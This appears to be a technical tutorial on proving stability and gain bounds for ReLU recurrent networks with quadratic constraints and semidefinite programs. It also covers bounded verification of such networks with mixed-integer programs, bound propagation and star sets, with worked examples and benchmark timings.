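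One step can lengthen the state by a factor of 1.44, so the state's ordinary length can't be used to prove stability. But the weighted sum $h_1^2 + 10\,h_2^2$, which gives the second unit more weight, shrinks at every step without input. The weights 1 and 10 form the diagonal of a matrix $P$, and computing a certificate is largely a search for such a $P$.

### Separating the linear part from the activations

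The calculation starts by splitting the network into a linear part, which is easy to analyze, and its activation functions. Write $x_t = h_{t-1}$ for the state before step $t$, $v_t$ for the values that enter the activations and $w_t$ for the values that leave them. Without biases, a simple recurrent network becomes

$$v_t = W x_t + U u_t, \qquad w_t = \phi(v_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = w_t, \qquad y_t = C w_t.$$

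```
u_t ---> [ linear part: W, U, C ] ---> y_t
            ^               |
        w_t |               | v_t
            +--- [ReLU] <---+
```

Control theorists call this a Lurye system. Only the box marked ReLU is nonlinear, and the method replaces it with inequalities that its inputs and outputs always satisfy. An inequality that is quadratic in $v$ and $w$ is a quadratic constraint. For ReLU, and for any activation that passes through zero with a slope between 0 and 1, one such constraint is

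$$w_i (v_i - w_i) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every unit } i,$$

because $w_i$ always lies between 0 and $v_i$.

### The matrix inequality and its proof

To prove a gain of at most $\gamma$, it is enough to find a quadratic function $V(x) = x^\top P x$ that is never negative and satisfies, at every step,

$$V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t) + |y_t|^2 \le \gamma^2 |u_t|^2.$$

This is a dissipation inequality. If $V$ is the energy stored in the state, the inequality limits the output energy plus the increase in storage to $\gamma^2$ times the input energy. It only has to hold for values of $v$ and $w$ that the activation can produce, so one adds the quadratic constraints, each with a weight $\lambda_i \ge 0$ called a multiplier, and looks for

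$$V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t) + |y_t|^2 - \gamma^2|u_t|^2 + 2\sum_i \lambda_i w_i(v_i - w_i) < 0$$

for all vectors $x$, $w$ and $u$ that are not all zero. The added sum is never negative for the real activation, so removing it leaves the dissipation inequality. What remains is a quadratic expression in $x$, $w$ and $u$. With the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix $\Lambda$, it is negative exactly when

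$$\begin{pmatrix} -P & W^\top \Lambda & 0 \\ \Lambda W & P + C^\top C - 2\Lambda & \Lambda U \\ 0 & U^\top \Lambda & -\gamma^2 I \end{pmatrix} \prec 0.$$

The symbol $\prec 0$ means that the quadratic expression built from the matrix is negative for every nonzero vector. Since $W$, $U$ and $C$ are known, the unknowns $P$, $\Lambda$ and $\gamma^2$ appear only linearly. The condition is therefore a linear matrix inequality (LMI), and a semidefinite program (SDP) solver can search for the unknowns that give the smallest $\gamma^2$.

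Network A has one unit, so the search fits on paper. With $W = 0.5$ and $U = C = 1$, the best choice is $P = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$, which gives

$$h_t^2 - h_{t-1}^2 + y_t^2 - 4u_t^2 \;=\; -(h_{t-1} - h_t)^2 - (h_t - 2u_t)^2 - 4h_t(v_t - h_t).$$

Multiplying out both sides, with $v_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + u_t$ and $y_t = h_t$, confirms the equation. Nothing on the right can be positive, so

$$h_t^2 - h_{t-1}^2 + y_t^2 \le 4u_t^2.$$

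Adding up these inequalities for steps 1 to $T$ cancels every state except the first and the last:

$$h_T^2 - h_0^2 + \sum_{t=1}^T y_t^2 \le 4\sum_{t=1}^T u_t^2.$$

The network starts at $h_0 = 0$, and $h_T^2$ can be dropped because it is not negative. The outputs therefore have at most four times the energy of the inputs, so the gain is at most 2. This bound holds for every sequence length because the argument examined one step, for arbitrary values of the state, and $T$ entered only when the steps were added. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove the general case in the same way, and the small $\varepsilon$ in their inequality comes from the strictness of the LMI.

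Before minimizing $\gamma$, it is worth checking whether any finite $\gamma$ exists. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that this depends only on the blocks of the matrix for $x$ and $w$. For network B these blocks are

$$\begin{pmatrix} -P & \lambda \\ \lambda & P + 1 - 2\lambda \end{pmatrix}.$$

A $2 \times 2$ matrix of this kind must have a positive determinant, but this determinant is $-(P - \lambda)^2 - P$, which cannot be positive. The LMI is therefore infeasible for every $\gamma$, as it must be for a network without a finite gain.

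### Constraints for ReLU alone

The constraint used for network A covers every activation whose slope lies between 0 and 1, including the identity $\phi(v) = v$. It cost nothing there, since removing the ReLU from network A leaves the gain at 2. In other networks it costs everything. Consider

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2h_{t-1} + u_t), \qquad y_t = h_t, \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

The state is never negative, so the feedback can only lower the next state, and $h_t$ never exceeds $\max(0, u_t)$. The gain is exactly 1. If the identity replaced the ReLU, the state would double in size at every step. A certificate built from slope constraints must also hold for the identity, so no such certificate exists for this network.

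ReLU satisfies stronger conditions. Its output is never negative and never below its input, and one of the two differences is always zero:

$$w_i \ge 0, \qquad w_i - v_i \ge 0, \qquad w_i(v_i - w_i) = 0.$$

Because the last condition is an equation, its multiplier may have either sign. The other two are linear, and multiplying them in pairs makes them quadratic. For any two units $i$ and $j$,

$$w_i w_j \ge 0, \qquad w_i(w_j - v_j) \ge 0, \qquad (w_i - v_i)(w_j - v_j) \ge 0.$$

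There are also slope constraints that link two units, $(w_i - w_j)\big(v_i - v_j - (w_i - w_j)\big) \ge 0$.

*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes every quadratic constraint that a layer of $n$ ReLU units satisfies. Each unit is either on or off, so there are $2^n$ patterns. Within one pattern the layer is linear, and each input is a nonnegative number times a fixed sign. A quadratic constraint therefore holds exactly when, for each pattern, a certain matrix is copositive, meaning that its quadratic form is nonnegative on every nonnegative vector.

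Checking whether a matrix is copositive is hard in general, so the paper uses a stricter condition that an SDP can handle. The matrix must be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and one with no negative entries. The two conditions are equivalent for up to four units but can differ for five or more. The number of patterns also limits the method, since 20 units have more than a million.

One test used a network with four states and four ReLU units, and a factor $\alpha$ set the strength of the ReLU feedback. With only the complementarity equation and the products of nonnegative quantities, the SDP became infeasible at $\alpha \approx 0.70$. With the complete set of constraints, it stayed feasible up to about 1.10. The same paper proves that the slope constraints linking two units add nothing once the ReLU-specific ones are in use.

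### Constraints that link several steps

Even the complete set fails for the network with $-2h_{t-1}$ if it covers only one step. The proof of the dissipation inequality has to cover every state, including negative ones that the network never reaches. From a state of −1 with no input, the next state is 2, and $V(x) = Px^2$ rises from $P$ to $4P$. The previous step rules out the state −1, because the state is the output of that step's ReLU and cannot be negative.

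A constraint across two steps supplies it. Both $h_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ are nonnegative, so $h_t h_{t-1} \ge 0$, and

$$y_t^2 - u_t^2 = -(h_t - u_t)^2 - 2h_t(v_t - h_t) - 4h_t h_{t-1}.$$

The middle term on the right is zero for ReLU and the others are not positive. Each output is therefore no larger in size than the input at the same step, which proves the exact gain of 1.

In their 2024 stability paper, Vahedi Noori and colleagues obtained constraints of this kind by lifting, which means treating $N$ consecutive steps as one step with $N$ times as many units. They tested the method on a benchmark with two states, one ReLU and negative feedback of strength $\alpha$. No method that uses only slope bounds can certify stability beyond $\alpha = 1.087$, because replacing the ReLU with the identity, which satisfies the same bounds, makes the system unstable there.

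| Steps lifted together | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest $\alpha$ proved stable, ReLU constraints | 0.65 | 0.65 | 4.3 | 33.5 | 181.5 |
| Largest $\alpha$ proved stable, slope constraints | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

They also simulated the ReLU system at $\alpha = 100$ from 20 random starting states, and every run returned to zero. Simulations cannot prove stability, but a run that diverged would have exposed an error in the certificate.

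A lifted window ends where the next one begins, so no constraint connects the last step of one window to the first step of the next. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) avoids the gap. A filter stores the last $N$ values of $v$ and $w$, and the constraint is a quadratic inequality on the stored values, summed over time:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t^\top M r_t \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } T,$$

where $r_t$ lists the current and stored values and $M$ contains the multipliers. The proof needs the sum to be nonnegative at every $T$, which control theorists call a hard IQC. A soft IQC holds only in the limit of infinite time, and one cannot drop its partial sums from the dissipation inequality. The stored values become part of the state, so $P$ grows with $N$, but the rest of the proof is unchanged.

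*Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) derived such constraints for a single ReLU. In March 2026 Vahedi Noori and colleagues extended them to a whole layer, with constraints such as $w_i(t)\,w_j(t-1) \ge 0$ that link any two units at any two steps up to $N$ apart. Their example has two ReLU units, two inputs, one output and a linear part with four modes that decay by 2 to 9 percent per step. The table gives upper bounds on its $\ell_2$ gain.

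| Constraints | $N=0$ | $N=1$ | $N=2$ | $N=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, filter with $N$ stored steps | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 |
| ReLU, $N+1$ steps lifted together | 4.017 | 3.761 | 3.410 | 2.357 |
| Slope, filter with $N$ stored steps | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 |
| Slope, $N+1$ steps lifted together | 14.22 | 8.910 | 6.473 | 3.308 |

The upper bound on the gain stops improving at 1.698 with slope constraints and a filter, but falls to 1.136 with ReLU constraints. A single pulse of 1 at the first input switches on the first ReLU, which is also the output. The feedback that follows is negative, so both units stay off afterwards. The output energy equals the input energy, so the true gain is at least 1 and the bound of 1.136 is at most 14 percent too high. The researchers chose this small example, which they call academic, and the gap could be larger in trained networks.

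They also show that the best bound cannot get worse as $N$ grows. To extend a certificate from $N$ to $N+1$, one sets the multipliers for the additional stored step to zero and fills the new rows and columns of $P$ with zeros. This leaves zeros where the LMI requires negative numbers. Adding a small positive weight on the new stored values fixes this, because each stored value leaves the filter after a fixed number of steps. The result applies to the exact optimum, so a numerical solver may still return a slightly worse bound for a larger $N$.

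### Comparing two runs

An incremental gain bound applies the same calculation to the difference between two runs $a$ and $b$, with $\Delta v = v^a - v^b$ and the other differences defined likewise. The linear part applies to the differences unchanged, and the biases cancel. The activations are harder to handle because their constraints now have to hold for $\Delta v$ and $\Delta w$. The next table shows whether the constraints hold for two units on specific changes.

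| Constraint for one run | Situation of the two units | $\Delta v$ | $\Delta w$ | Value with differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1w_2 \ge 0$ | both on | $(1,-1)$ | $(1,-1)$ | −1 |
| $w_1(w_2 - v_2) \ge 0$ | first on, second off | $(1,1)$ | $(1,0)$ | −1 |
| $(w_1-v_1)(w_2-v_2) \ge 0$ | both off | $(1,-1)$ | $(0,0)$ | −1 |
| $(w_1-w_2)\big(v_1-v_2-(w_1-w_2)\big) \ge 0$ | first on, second off | $(1,1)$ | $(1,0)$ | −1 |

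All four fail, including the slope constraint between units. The constraint on a single unit still holds in a weaker form. If a unit's input rises from −1 to 1, then $\Delta v = 2$, $\Delta w = 1$ and $\Delta w(\Delta v - \Delta w) = 1$, so the product is no longer always zero. Because it is never negative, its multiplier must be nonnegative, whereas the plain gain allowed either sign.

This agrees with the conditions in the literature. Revay and colleagues use one positive multiplier per unit and no coupling between units. In *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints*, Vahedi Noori and colleagues describe every incremental constraint that ReLU satisfies, this time with $4^n$ copositivity conditions, because each run has its own pattern of active units. They had conjectured that the nonnegative diagonal multipliers were the whole set, and then found a further class:

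$$(\Delta v_1 - \Delta v_2)^2 + 2\,\Delta w_1 \Delta w_2 \ge 0.$$

The output changes may now have opposite signs, but only if the input changes differ enough to compensate. On a feed-forward network with three ReLU units, the diagonal multipliers gave a Lipschitz bound of 1.2528. Adding the new class did not change the bound, but the complete set lowered it to 1.1817. The largest ratio of output change to input change among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the lower bound of the two is exact to four decimals.

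The certificate for network A uses only the surviving constraint. The multiplier on that constraint was 2, which is positive, so the equation above still holds when every variable is replaced by its difference, and the incremental gain is also at most 2. The certificate for the network with $-2h_{t-1}$ does not carry over, and that network has no finite incremental gain, although its gain is 1. If its inputs are 1, 3, 3, 3 and so on, its state is always 1. If the first input is 1.1 instead, the states are 1.1, 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6, 0, 3, 0, 3, with the last two values repeating forever. The inputs differ only at the first step, but the difference between the states has infinite energy.

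### From the matrix P to an invariant ellipsoid

The gain of network A gave a weak limit on single outputs, 20 after 100 steps. The matrix behind the gain contains more than that. Since $y_t = h_t$, the dissipation inequality for one step reads

$$h_t^2 \le \tfrac12 h_{t-1}^2 + 2u_t^2.$$

If $h_{t-1}^2 \le 4$ and $|u_t| \le 1$, then $h_t^2 \le 2 + 2 = 4$. The set of states with $|h| \le 2$ is therefore invariant, and no output exceeds 2.

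The same step works for any network. Suppose that the certificate leaves a margin $\varepsilon$, that every input vector has length at most $\bar u$, and that $p_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $P$, so that $V(x) \le p_{\max}|x|^2$. Then

$$V(x_{t+1}) \le V(x_t) - \varepsilon|x_t|^2 + \gamma^2\bar u^2 \le \Big(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{p_{\max}}\Big) V(x_t) + \gamma^2\bar u^2,$$

and the set of states with $V(x) \le \gamma^2\bar u^2\, p_{\max}/\varepsilon$ is invariant. Its boundary is an ellipse in two dimensions and an ellipsoid in more. A small margin makes this set very large, so it is better to ask the SDP for a fixed rate of decay than to use whatever margin a gain calculation happens to leave.

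The bound for the two-unit network depends heavily on $P$. Add an input $u_t$ with both entries between −1 and 1, and measure the state by $\|h\|_P = \sqrt{h_1^2 + q\,h_2^2}$. For $q = 10$, one step multiplies this length by at most 0.9736, and the input adds at most $\sqrt{11} \approx 3.32$. A state of length at most $r$ therefore stays within $r$ if $0.9736\,r + 3.32 \le r$, which holds for $r$ of about 126 or more.

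| Certificate | Factor per step | Limit on $h_1$ | Limit on $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ with diagonal 1, 10 | 0.974 | 126 | 40 |
| $P$ with diagonal 1, 25 | 0.906 | 54.4 | 10.9 |
| Largest values the network approaches | | 30 | 5 |

Both ellipsoids are valid proofs. The choice 1, 10 was good enough to show contraction, but for an output limit the SDP should optimize the size of the ellipsoid.

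### Training a network that already has a certificate

Instead of searching for a certificate after training, one can restrict training to networks that have one. The LMI must then hold while $W$ is still changing, so $\Lambda$ and $W$ are both unknown, and their product $\Lambda W$ makes the condition nonlinear. The set of allowed networks is not convex, which makes it hard to stay within the set during training.

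Revay and colleagues avoid the product of $\Lambda$ and $W$ by training $\Lambda W$ as a single matrix and recovering $W$ afterwards by dividing by $\Lambda$. A second redundant matrix $E$, which multiplies the next state, removes the products with $P$. The resulting LMI is jointly linear in the network's parameters, the multipliers and the certificate. Training starts from values that satisfy the LMI and minimizes the prediction error plus a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without limit near the boundary of the allowed set. A line search rejects any update that would leave the set, so the network has a certificate at every stage of training.

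A test of the method used ten states and data from four simulated masses joined by springs and dampers. Each pass through the training data took twice as long as for an LSTM. The restriction allows every stable linear system, so it does not exclude simple models with long memories.

Revay and Manchester tested an earlier version on human walking, predicting the joint angles of the left leg from the other limbs. Networks with their contraction condition had lower errors than unconstrained ones on the participant they examined in detail, and some unconstrained networks became unstable, with errors that grew without limit. Fixing $P$ to the identity, as a simple limit on how much $W$ can stretch a vector does, gave worse predictions and would also reject the two-unit network above.

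Later researchers moved to the recurrent equilibrium network (REN). Its activations also feed back into one another within a step:

$$w_t = \sigma(D_{11}w_t + C_1x_t + D_{12}u_t + b).$$

Because $w_t$ appears on both sides, each step requires solving an equation for it. The certificate also guarantees that this equation has exactly one solution. *R2DN* (2025) explains that many multi-layer networks are special cases of this form.

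For large RENs, *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) describes enforcing the matrix inequalities during training as often intractable. The alternative is a direct parameterization, a formula that turns any list of real numbers into a network that satisfies the inequalities. A one-unit example is $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(\tanh(\theta)\,h_{t-1} + u_t)$. The factor $\tanh(\theta)$ lies strictly between −1 and 1 for any real $\theta$, so the network always contracts. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore train it without a barrier or projection.

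*Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses RENs for this reason to learn controllers for aircraft in fast flight. *R2DN* proposes a parameterization intended to scale to larger networks. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2025) adds conditions under which the network has an inverse that also contracts, so one can recover the input from the output while amplifying errors by at most a known factor.

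A certificate by construction proves only contraction or a gain bound that the designer fixed in advance. A limit on the output or a condition on one class of inputs needs a separate proof. Rounding the weights or removing units after training changes $W$, so the LMI must be rechecked for the new network.

### When the calculation fails

An infeasible SDP does not show that the network is unstable. The next step that takes the least compute is the stability test without $\gamma$. If that is also infeasible, the ReLU-specific constraints and a longer horizon are worth trying, since they raised $\alpha$ from 0.65 to 181.5 on the benchmark above without any change to the network.

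**An equilibrium away from zero.** The plain gain LMI assumes that zero input keeps the network at zero. A bias usually breaks this assumption, as the constant 0.1 did in network A by moving its resting state to 0.2. One can instead measure the state from the equilibrium $x_\star$ and use $V(x) = (x - x_\star)^\top P (x - x_\star)$, as Hashemi and colleagues do for a linear system with a neural network controller. This also shifts the activation. Measured from 0.2, the ReLU of network A becomes $\max(-0.2, v)$, which still satisfies slope constraints but can be negative, so the ReLU-specific constraints no longer hold. A constant input moves the equilibrium again, so the incremental gain is a more useful certificate for networks with varying inputs.

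**A bound that holds only in a region.** Some networks are stable only near their equilibrium. Take $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.5h_{t-1} - 1 + u_t)$ with $|u_t| \le 0.2$. From a state between 0 and 0.5, the ReLU is off and the next state is 0. From a state of 3 with no input, the states grow without limit: 3.5, 4.25, 5.375 and so on. An LMI that uses slope 0 for this unit is valid for states between 0 and 0.5, so the proof must also show that the state stays in that range. Here it does, because the next state is always 0. The usual way to show this for other networks is to find an invariant ellipsoid inside the region where the constraints hold. Hashemi and colleagues estimate such an ellipsoid for their controlled system. The certificate then applies only to runs that start inside the ellipsoid and whose inputs, if any, stay within the assumed limits.

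**Solver tolerance.** SDP solvers round numbers and accept matrices that slightly violate the inequality. The optimum lies on the boundary of the feasible set, where small errors matter most. For network A with $P = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$, suppose a solver reports $\gamma^2 = 3.9999$. With $h_{t-1} = h_t = 2$ and $u_t = 1$, the expression that has to be negative equals $+0.0001$. The claimed bound on the gain is just under 2, which is false because the gain is exactly 2.

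The remedy is to give up a little of the bound. With $\gamma^2 = 4.01$ and the same $P$ and $\lambda$, the matrix with all its signs reversed is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -2 \\ 0 & -2 & 4.01 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix's upper-left blocks of size 1, 2 and 3 have determinants 1, 1 and 0.01. Exact arithmetic confirms that all three are positive, so the gain is below 2.003. After training with a penalty, the certificate has to be recomputed from the final weights and checked the same way. Revay and Manchester raise their penalty only when the network violates the stability condition by more than 0.001, so a trained network can still violate it slightly.

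## Checking a fixed number of steps with a solver

When the search for a certificate fails, but the requirement covers a fixed number of steps and the network uses ReLU, a complete solver can still determine whether the requirement holds. The problem is usually written as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be integers.

### From the network to constraints

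One first fixes $T$ and writes the state equation once for every step, as in unrolling. The equation $v_t = W h_{t-1} + U u_t + b$ is already linear. The equation $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(v_t)$ is not, and this is where whole-number variables come in. Suppose the value $v$ that enters a unit lies between $-L$ and $M$, where $L$ and $M$ are positive. One binary variable $\delta$ then describes the output $w$ exactly:

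$$w \ge 0, \qquad w \ge v, \qquad w \le M\delta, \qquad w \le v + L(1-\delta), \qquad \delta \in \{0,1\}.$$

When $\delta = 1$, the fourth inequality becomes $w \le v$, so $w = v$ and the unit is on. When $\delta = 0$, the third becomes $w \le 0$, so $w = 0$ and the unit is off. This is the big-M encoding. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* abbreviates it as $w = \delta v$, but a linear solver cannot accept a product of two unknowns.

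A unit needs no binary variable if its input has the same sign for every allowed sequence. Verification papers call such a unit stable, and they call a unit unstable if it can be on or off. The program also needs constraints for the allowed inputs and for the negation of the output condition. If the program then has no solution, the requirement holds for length $T$.

The constants $L$ and $M$ have to be true bounds. If $M$ is too small, the constraints exclude runs that the real network can produce, and the solver may report a proof of something false. If $M$ is larger than necessary, the proof is still sound but takes longer.

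### Network B over five steps

The question is whether network B can output 16 or more at step 5, with inputs between −3 and 3. Its state is never negative, so $v_t \ge -3$ and $L = 3$. The bound $h_t \le 3t$ gives $M = 3t$. The full program, for $t = 1,\dots,5$ and $h_0 = 0$, is

$$\begin{aligned}
&-3 \le u_t \le 3, \qquad v_t = h_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad h_t \ge 0, \qquad h_t \ge v_t,\\
&h_t \le 3t\,\delta_t, \qquad h_t \le v_t + 3(1-\delta_t), \qquad \delta_t \in \{0,1\}, \qquad h_5 \ge 16.
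\end{aligned}$$

It has no solution, because $h_5 \le 15\,\delta_5 \le 15$. The solver can reject it without trying any combination of the binary variables.

If the constraint is $h_5 \ge 15$ instead of $h_5 \ge 16$, there is exactly one solution. The last unit must be on, so $h_5 = h_4 + u_5$. Since $h_4$ is at most 12 and $u_5$ at most 3, both must take their largest values, and the same argument applies to each earlier step. The solver returns the inputs 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, and running the network on these inputs confirms the violation without relying on the solver.

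The requirement that all five outputs stay below 16 has a negation with five alternatives. One can run five queries, or add a binary variable $z_t$ for each step and the constraints

$$h_t \ge 16\,z_t, \qquad z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_4 + z_5 \ge 1.$$

At least one $z_t$ must be 1, and the output at that step must be at least 16. Where $z_t = 0$, the inequality only requires $h_t \ge 0$, which is always true.

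MILP solvers round numbers, as SDP solvers do, and large constants magnify the rounding errors. Suppose $M$ is 1,000,000 and the solver treats $\delta = 0.00001$ as 0. The inequality $w \le M\delta$ then allows an output of 10 from a unit that should be off. Running the network on the returned inputs exposes a false counterexample of this kind. When the solver returns "no solution", there are no inputs to test, so the result depends on the solver's arithmetic.

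### What the solver does when bounds are not enough

Bounds alone were enough to answer the query about 16, but a small change to the input condition requires more computation from the solver. In the new query, network B runs for three steps on inputs between −3 and 3 that add up to at most 0, and the last output must stay below 4.

The requirement holds. The last state is the largest of $0$, $u_3$, $u_2+u_3$ and $u_1+u_2+u_3$. Since $u_1+u_2+u_3 \le 0$, we have $u_2+u_3 \le -u_1 \le 3$, and no other term exceeds 3.

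The solver has to find this out by search. It first lets each $\delta_t$ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the MILP into an ordinary linear program. The four inequalities then confine each unit to a triangle around the ReLU curve:

$$w \ge 0, \qquad w \ge v, \qquad w \le \frac{M(v+L)}{M+L}.$$

This relaxation allows states that the network cannot produce. With inputs −3, 0, 3, the network's states are 0, 0, 3, but the relaxed program also allows 0, 2, 6. Its maximum final output is 6, which is too loose a bound to prove that the output stays within the threshold of 4, so the solver starts to branch.

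The solver first sets $\delta_3 = 0$, which makes the last output 0 and closes that case. With $\delta_3 = 1$ the largest output is 5, so the solver also splits on $\delta_2$. If $\delta_2 = 0$, the second state is 0 and the output is $u_3 \le 3$. If $\delta_2 = 1$, the output is also at most 3, even though the first unit is still relaxed.

| Units that the solver treats exactly | none | step 3 | steps 2 and 3 | all three |
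|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on the last output | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The solver completes the proof by closing three cases, although three units have eight possible on/off patterns. In the worst case, it has to check nearly all the patterns.

Loose constants would have required an extra split. With $L = M = 1000$ for every unit, the relaxed program allows a first state of nearly 500 from an input of −3, and the solver cannot settle the last case until it also splits the first unit. Most improvements to the method therefore come from better bounds or fewer variables.

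### Copying the network or only its equations

By 2019 researchers already had MILP encodings for feed-forward networks, so the obvious approach was to convert the recurrent network into a feed-forward one. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian et al., 2019) does this for an agent that repeatedly observes an environment and acts on it. The requirements it verifies are either a condition that must hold after $k$ steps or an "until" condition with a limit of $k$ steps.

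A feed-forward network receives all its inputs at the first layer, but the fourth input is not used until the fourth layer, so later inputs have to pass through the layers in between. The paper describes two ways to do this. "Input on start" multiplies all inputs by $U$ at once and carries the results forward. "Input on demand" carries the raw inputs forward and multiplies each one by $U$ at the step that uses it.

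The paper's example has 3 hidden units, 2 inputs per step and 4 steps, so the recurrent network computes 12 hidden values. By the paper's definitions, the feed-forward network has 30 hidden nodes with input on start and 24 with input on demand. The additional nodes only carry numbers forward. They have to carry them unchanged, whereas a ReLU node would turn a stored −3 into 0.

An MILP has no layers, so the constraints of step 4 can refer to $u_4$ directly. In *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) describe the states reachable at step $t$ through the states at step $t-1$ and the new input, and add only the variables of the new step. The constraints for network B above have this form. They claim that the encoding uses fewer variables than unrolling and is therefore more efficient. The 2023 paper is a three-page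 abstract without experiments, but their 2025 successor paper timed the encoding.

### Bounds before the search

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* adds two procedures before solving the MILP. The first, bound propagation through time, starts with an interval for every state variable and updates the intervals over $T$ time steps of the network and its environment. If the final intervals satisfy the requirement, the proof is complete without a search. Otherwise, the second procedure, adaptive splitting, uses the intervals to fix as many of the MILP's binary variables as it can.

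The paper's example takes two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1 at every step, with $z_0 = 0$, and computes

$$y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad z_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_{t-1} + y_1 - y_2).$$

The requirement is $z \le 2$. Intervals give $y_1 \le 1$ and $y_2 \ge 0$, so $z$ can grow by at most 1 per step, and its upper bounds after one, two and three steps are 1, 2 and 3. This proves the requirement after two steps but not after three. In fact $z$ stays at 0, because $y_1 - y_2$ is never positive. It equals $-2x_1$ if $x_2 \ge x_1$ and $-(x_1+x_2)$ otherwise. The interval bounds are loose because they allow $y_1 = 1$ together with $y_2 = 0$, but $y_1 = 1$ requires $x_2 = 1$, and then $y_2$ is 1 too.

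Adaptive splitting uses the fact that $x_1 + x_2$ is never negative, so the unit $y_2$ is always on and needs no binary variable. The MILP then proves the requirement for three steps.

Linear bounds also work here, without any search. Instead of a number, each limit is a linear function of the inputs, so it records which inputs a value depends on. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes the standard choice for an unstable ReLU. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line is $v$ if $M \ge L$ and 0 otherwise. For the example this gives $y_1 \le (x_2 - x_1 + 1)/2$, while $y_2 = x_1 + x_2$ is exact. Subtracting leaves

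$$y_1 - y_2 \;\le\; \tfrac12\,(1 - 3x_1 - x_2) \;\le\; \tfrac12,$$

so $z$ grows by at most 0.5 per step and the requirement holds up to step 4. Linear bounds cost more than intervals but far less than a search over on/off patterns.

### The Lunar Lander comparison

The 2025 paper compared the three generations of the method on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags in unpredictable wind. The policy has two recurrent layers of 32 units and chooses at each step which engine to fire, if any. The paper tested whether the lander's angle is within a given limit after $t$ steps, for $t$ from 1 to 10 and limits of $\pi/30$, $\pi/20$ and $\pi/10$. Each run had at most 10,000 seconds on a 16-core workstation. The table gives the times in seconds for the limit $\pi/20$.

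| Steps $t$ | Unrolled feed-forward network (2019) | Step-by-step encoding (2023) | With bound propagation and adaptive splitting (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 6.7 | under 0.1 |
| 2 | 210.5 | 13.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 437.1 | 27.1 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 1,724.6 | 55.0 | 37.4 |
| 5 | 7,972.0 | 80.4 | 49.6 |
| 6 | over 10,000 | 99.7 | 72.3 |
| 7 | over 10,000 | 159.9 | 99.2 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 393.9 | 287.4 |
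| 9 | over 10,000 | 946.8 | 475.7 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 2,241.2 | 553.3 |

The oldest method timed out from step 6 onwards for all three limits. Most of the improvement came from dropping the feed-forward network, which made the query at step 5 about 100 times faster. The paper reports a roughly tenfold speed-up from adaptive splitting at larger horizons, but its figures show a factor of only 1.3 to 4 from step 4 to step 10. Bound propagation helped much more at the start, where it settled seven of the 30 questions on its own, all within the first three steps.

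The three methods ran on the same problem, so the ratios are a fair comparison of the encodings. The lander's motion involves sines and cosines, which the researchers replaced with piecewise-linear approximations. The results apply only to the approximated lander, unless the constraints also include the approximation error as extra uncertainty.

The same program handled a task in which two or four agents have to cover landmarks without colliding. Each agent's policy has two recurrent layers of 8 units. The paper reports that the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, in tests of up to nine steps.

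### Star sets

An MILP solver searches for one bad run. Reachable-set methods instead compute the states the network can be in after each step and check whether any of them is bad. For a proof, the computed set must contain every state that can occur, and it should contain as few others as possible.

A star set consists of a centre $c$, some basis vectors $g_i$ and linear constraints on their coefficients:

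$$\{\, c + \alpha_1 g_1 + \dots + \alpha_k g_k \;:\; A\alpha \le b \,\}.$$

Both operations that a ReLU network needs are easy in this form. A linear layer multiplies the centre and the basis vectors by its matrix, and cutting the set in two adds one constraint to each half. *NNV* (2020), a tool for verifying neural networks and the systems they control, uses star sets and reports that they are much faster than general polyhedra for the same task.

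In network A, the coefficient $\alpha_1 = u_1$ lies between −1 and 1. After one step the exact method has two stars. In one, the unit is on, the state is $\alpha_1$, and $0 \le \alpha_1 \le 1$. In the other, the unit is off, the state is 0, and $-1 \le \alpha_1 \le 0$. The second input adds a coefficient $\alpha_2$. In the first star the unit now receives $0.5\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$, which can have either sign, so the star splits. The second star also splits, which gives four stars after two steps. After $T$ steps, a single unit can produce $2^T$ stars.

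The approximate method keeps one star. For each unstable unit, it adds a new coefficient to represent the unit's output and confines it to the triangle around the ReLU curve. The set therefore grows by a few constraints per step and contains some states that cannot occur.

The coefficients also preserve the link to the inputs. If a star from the exact method reaches a bad state, the values of $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \dots$ that lead there give an input sequence that an engineer can replay. With the approximate method, that sequence may not reach a bad state.

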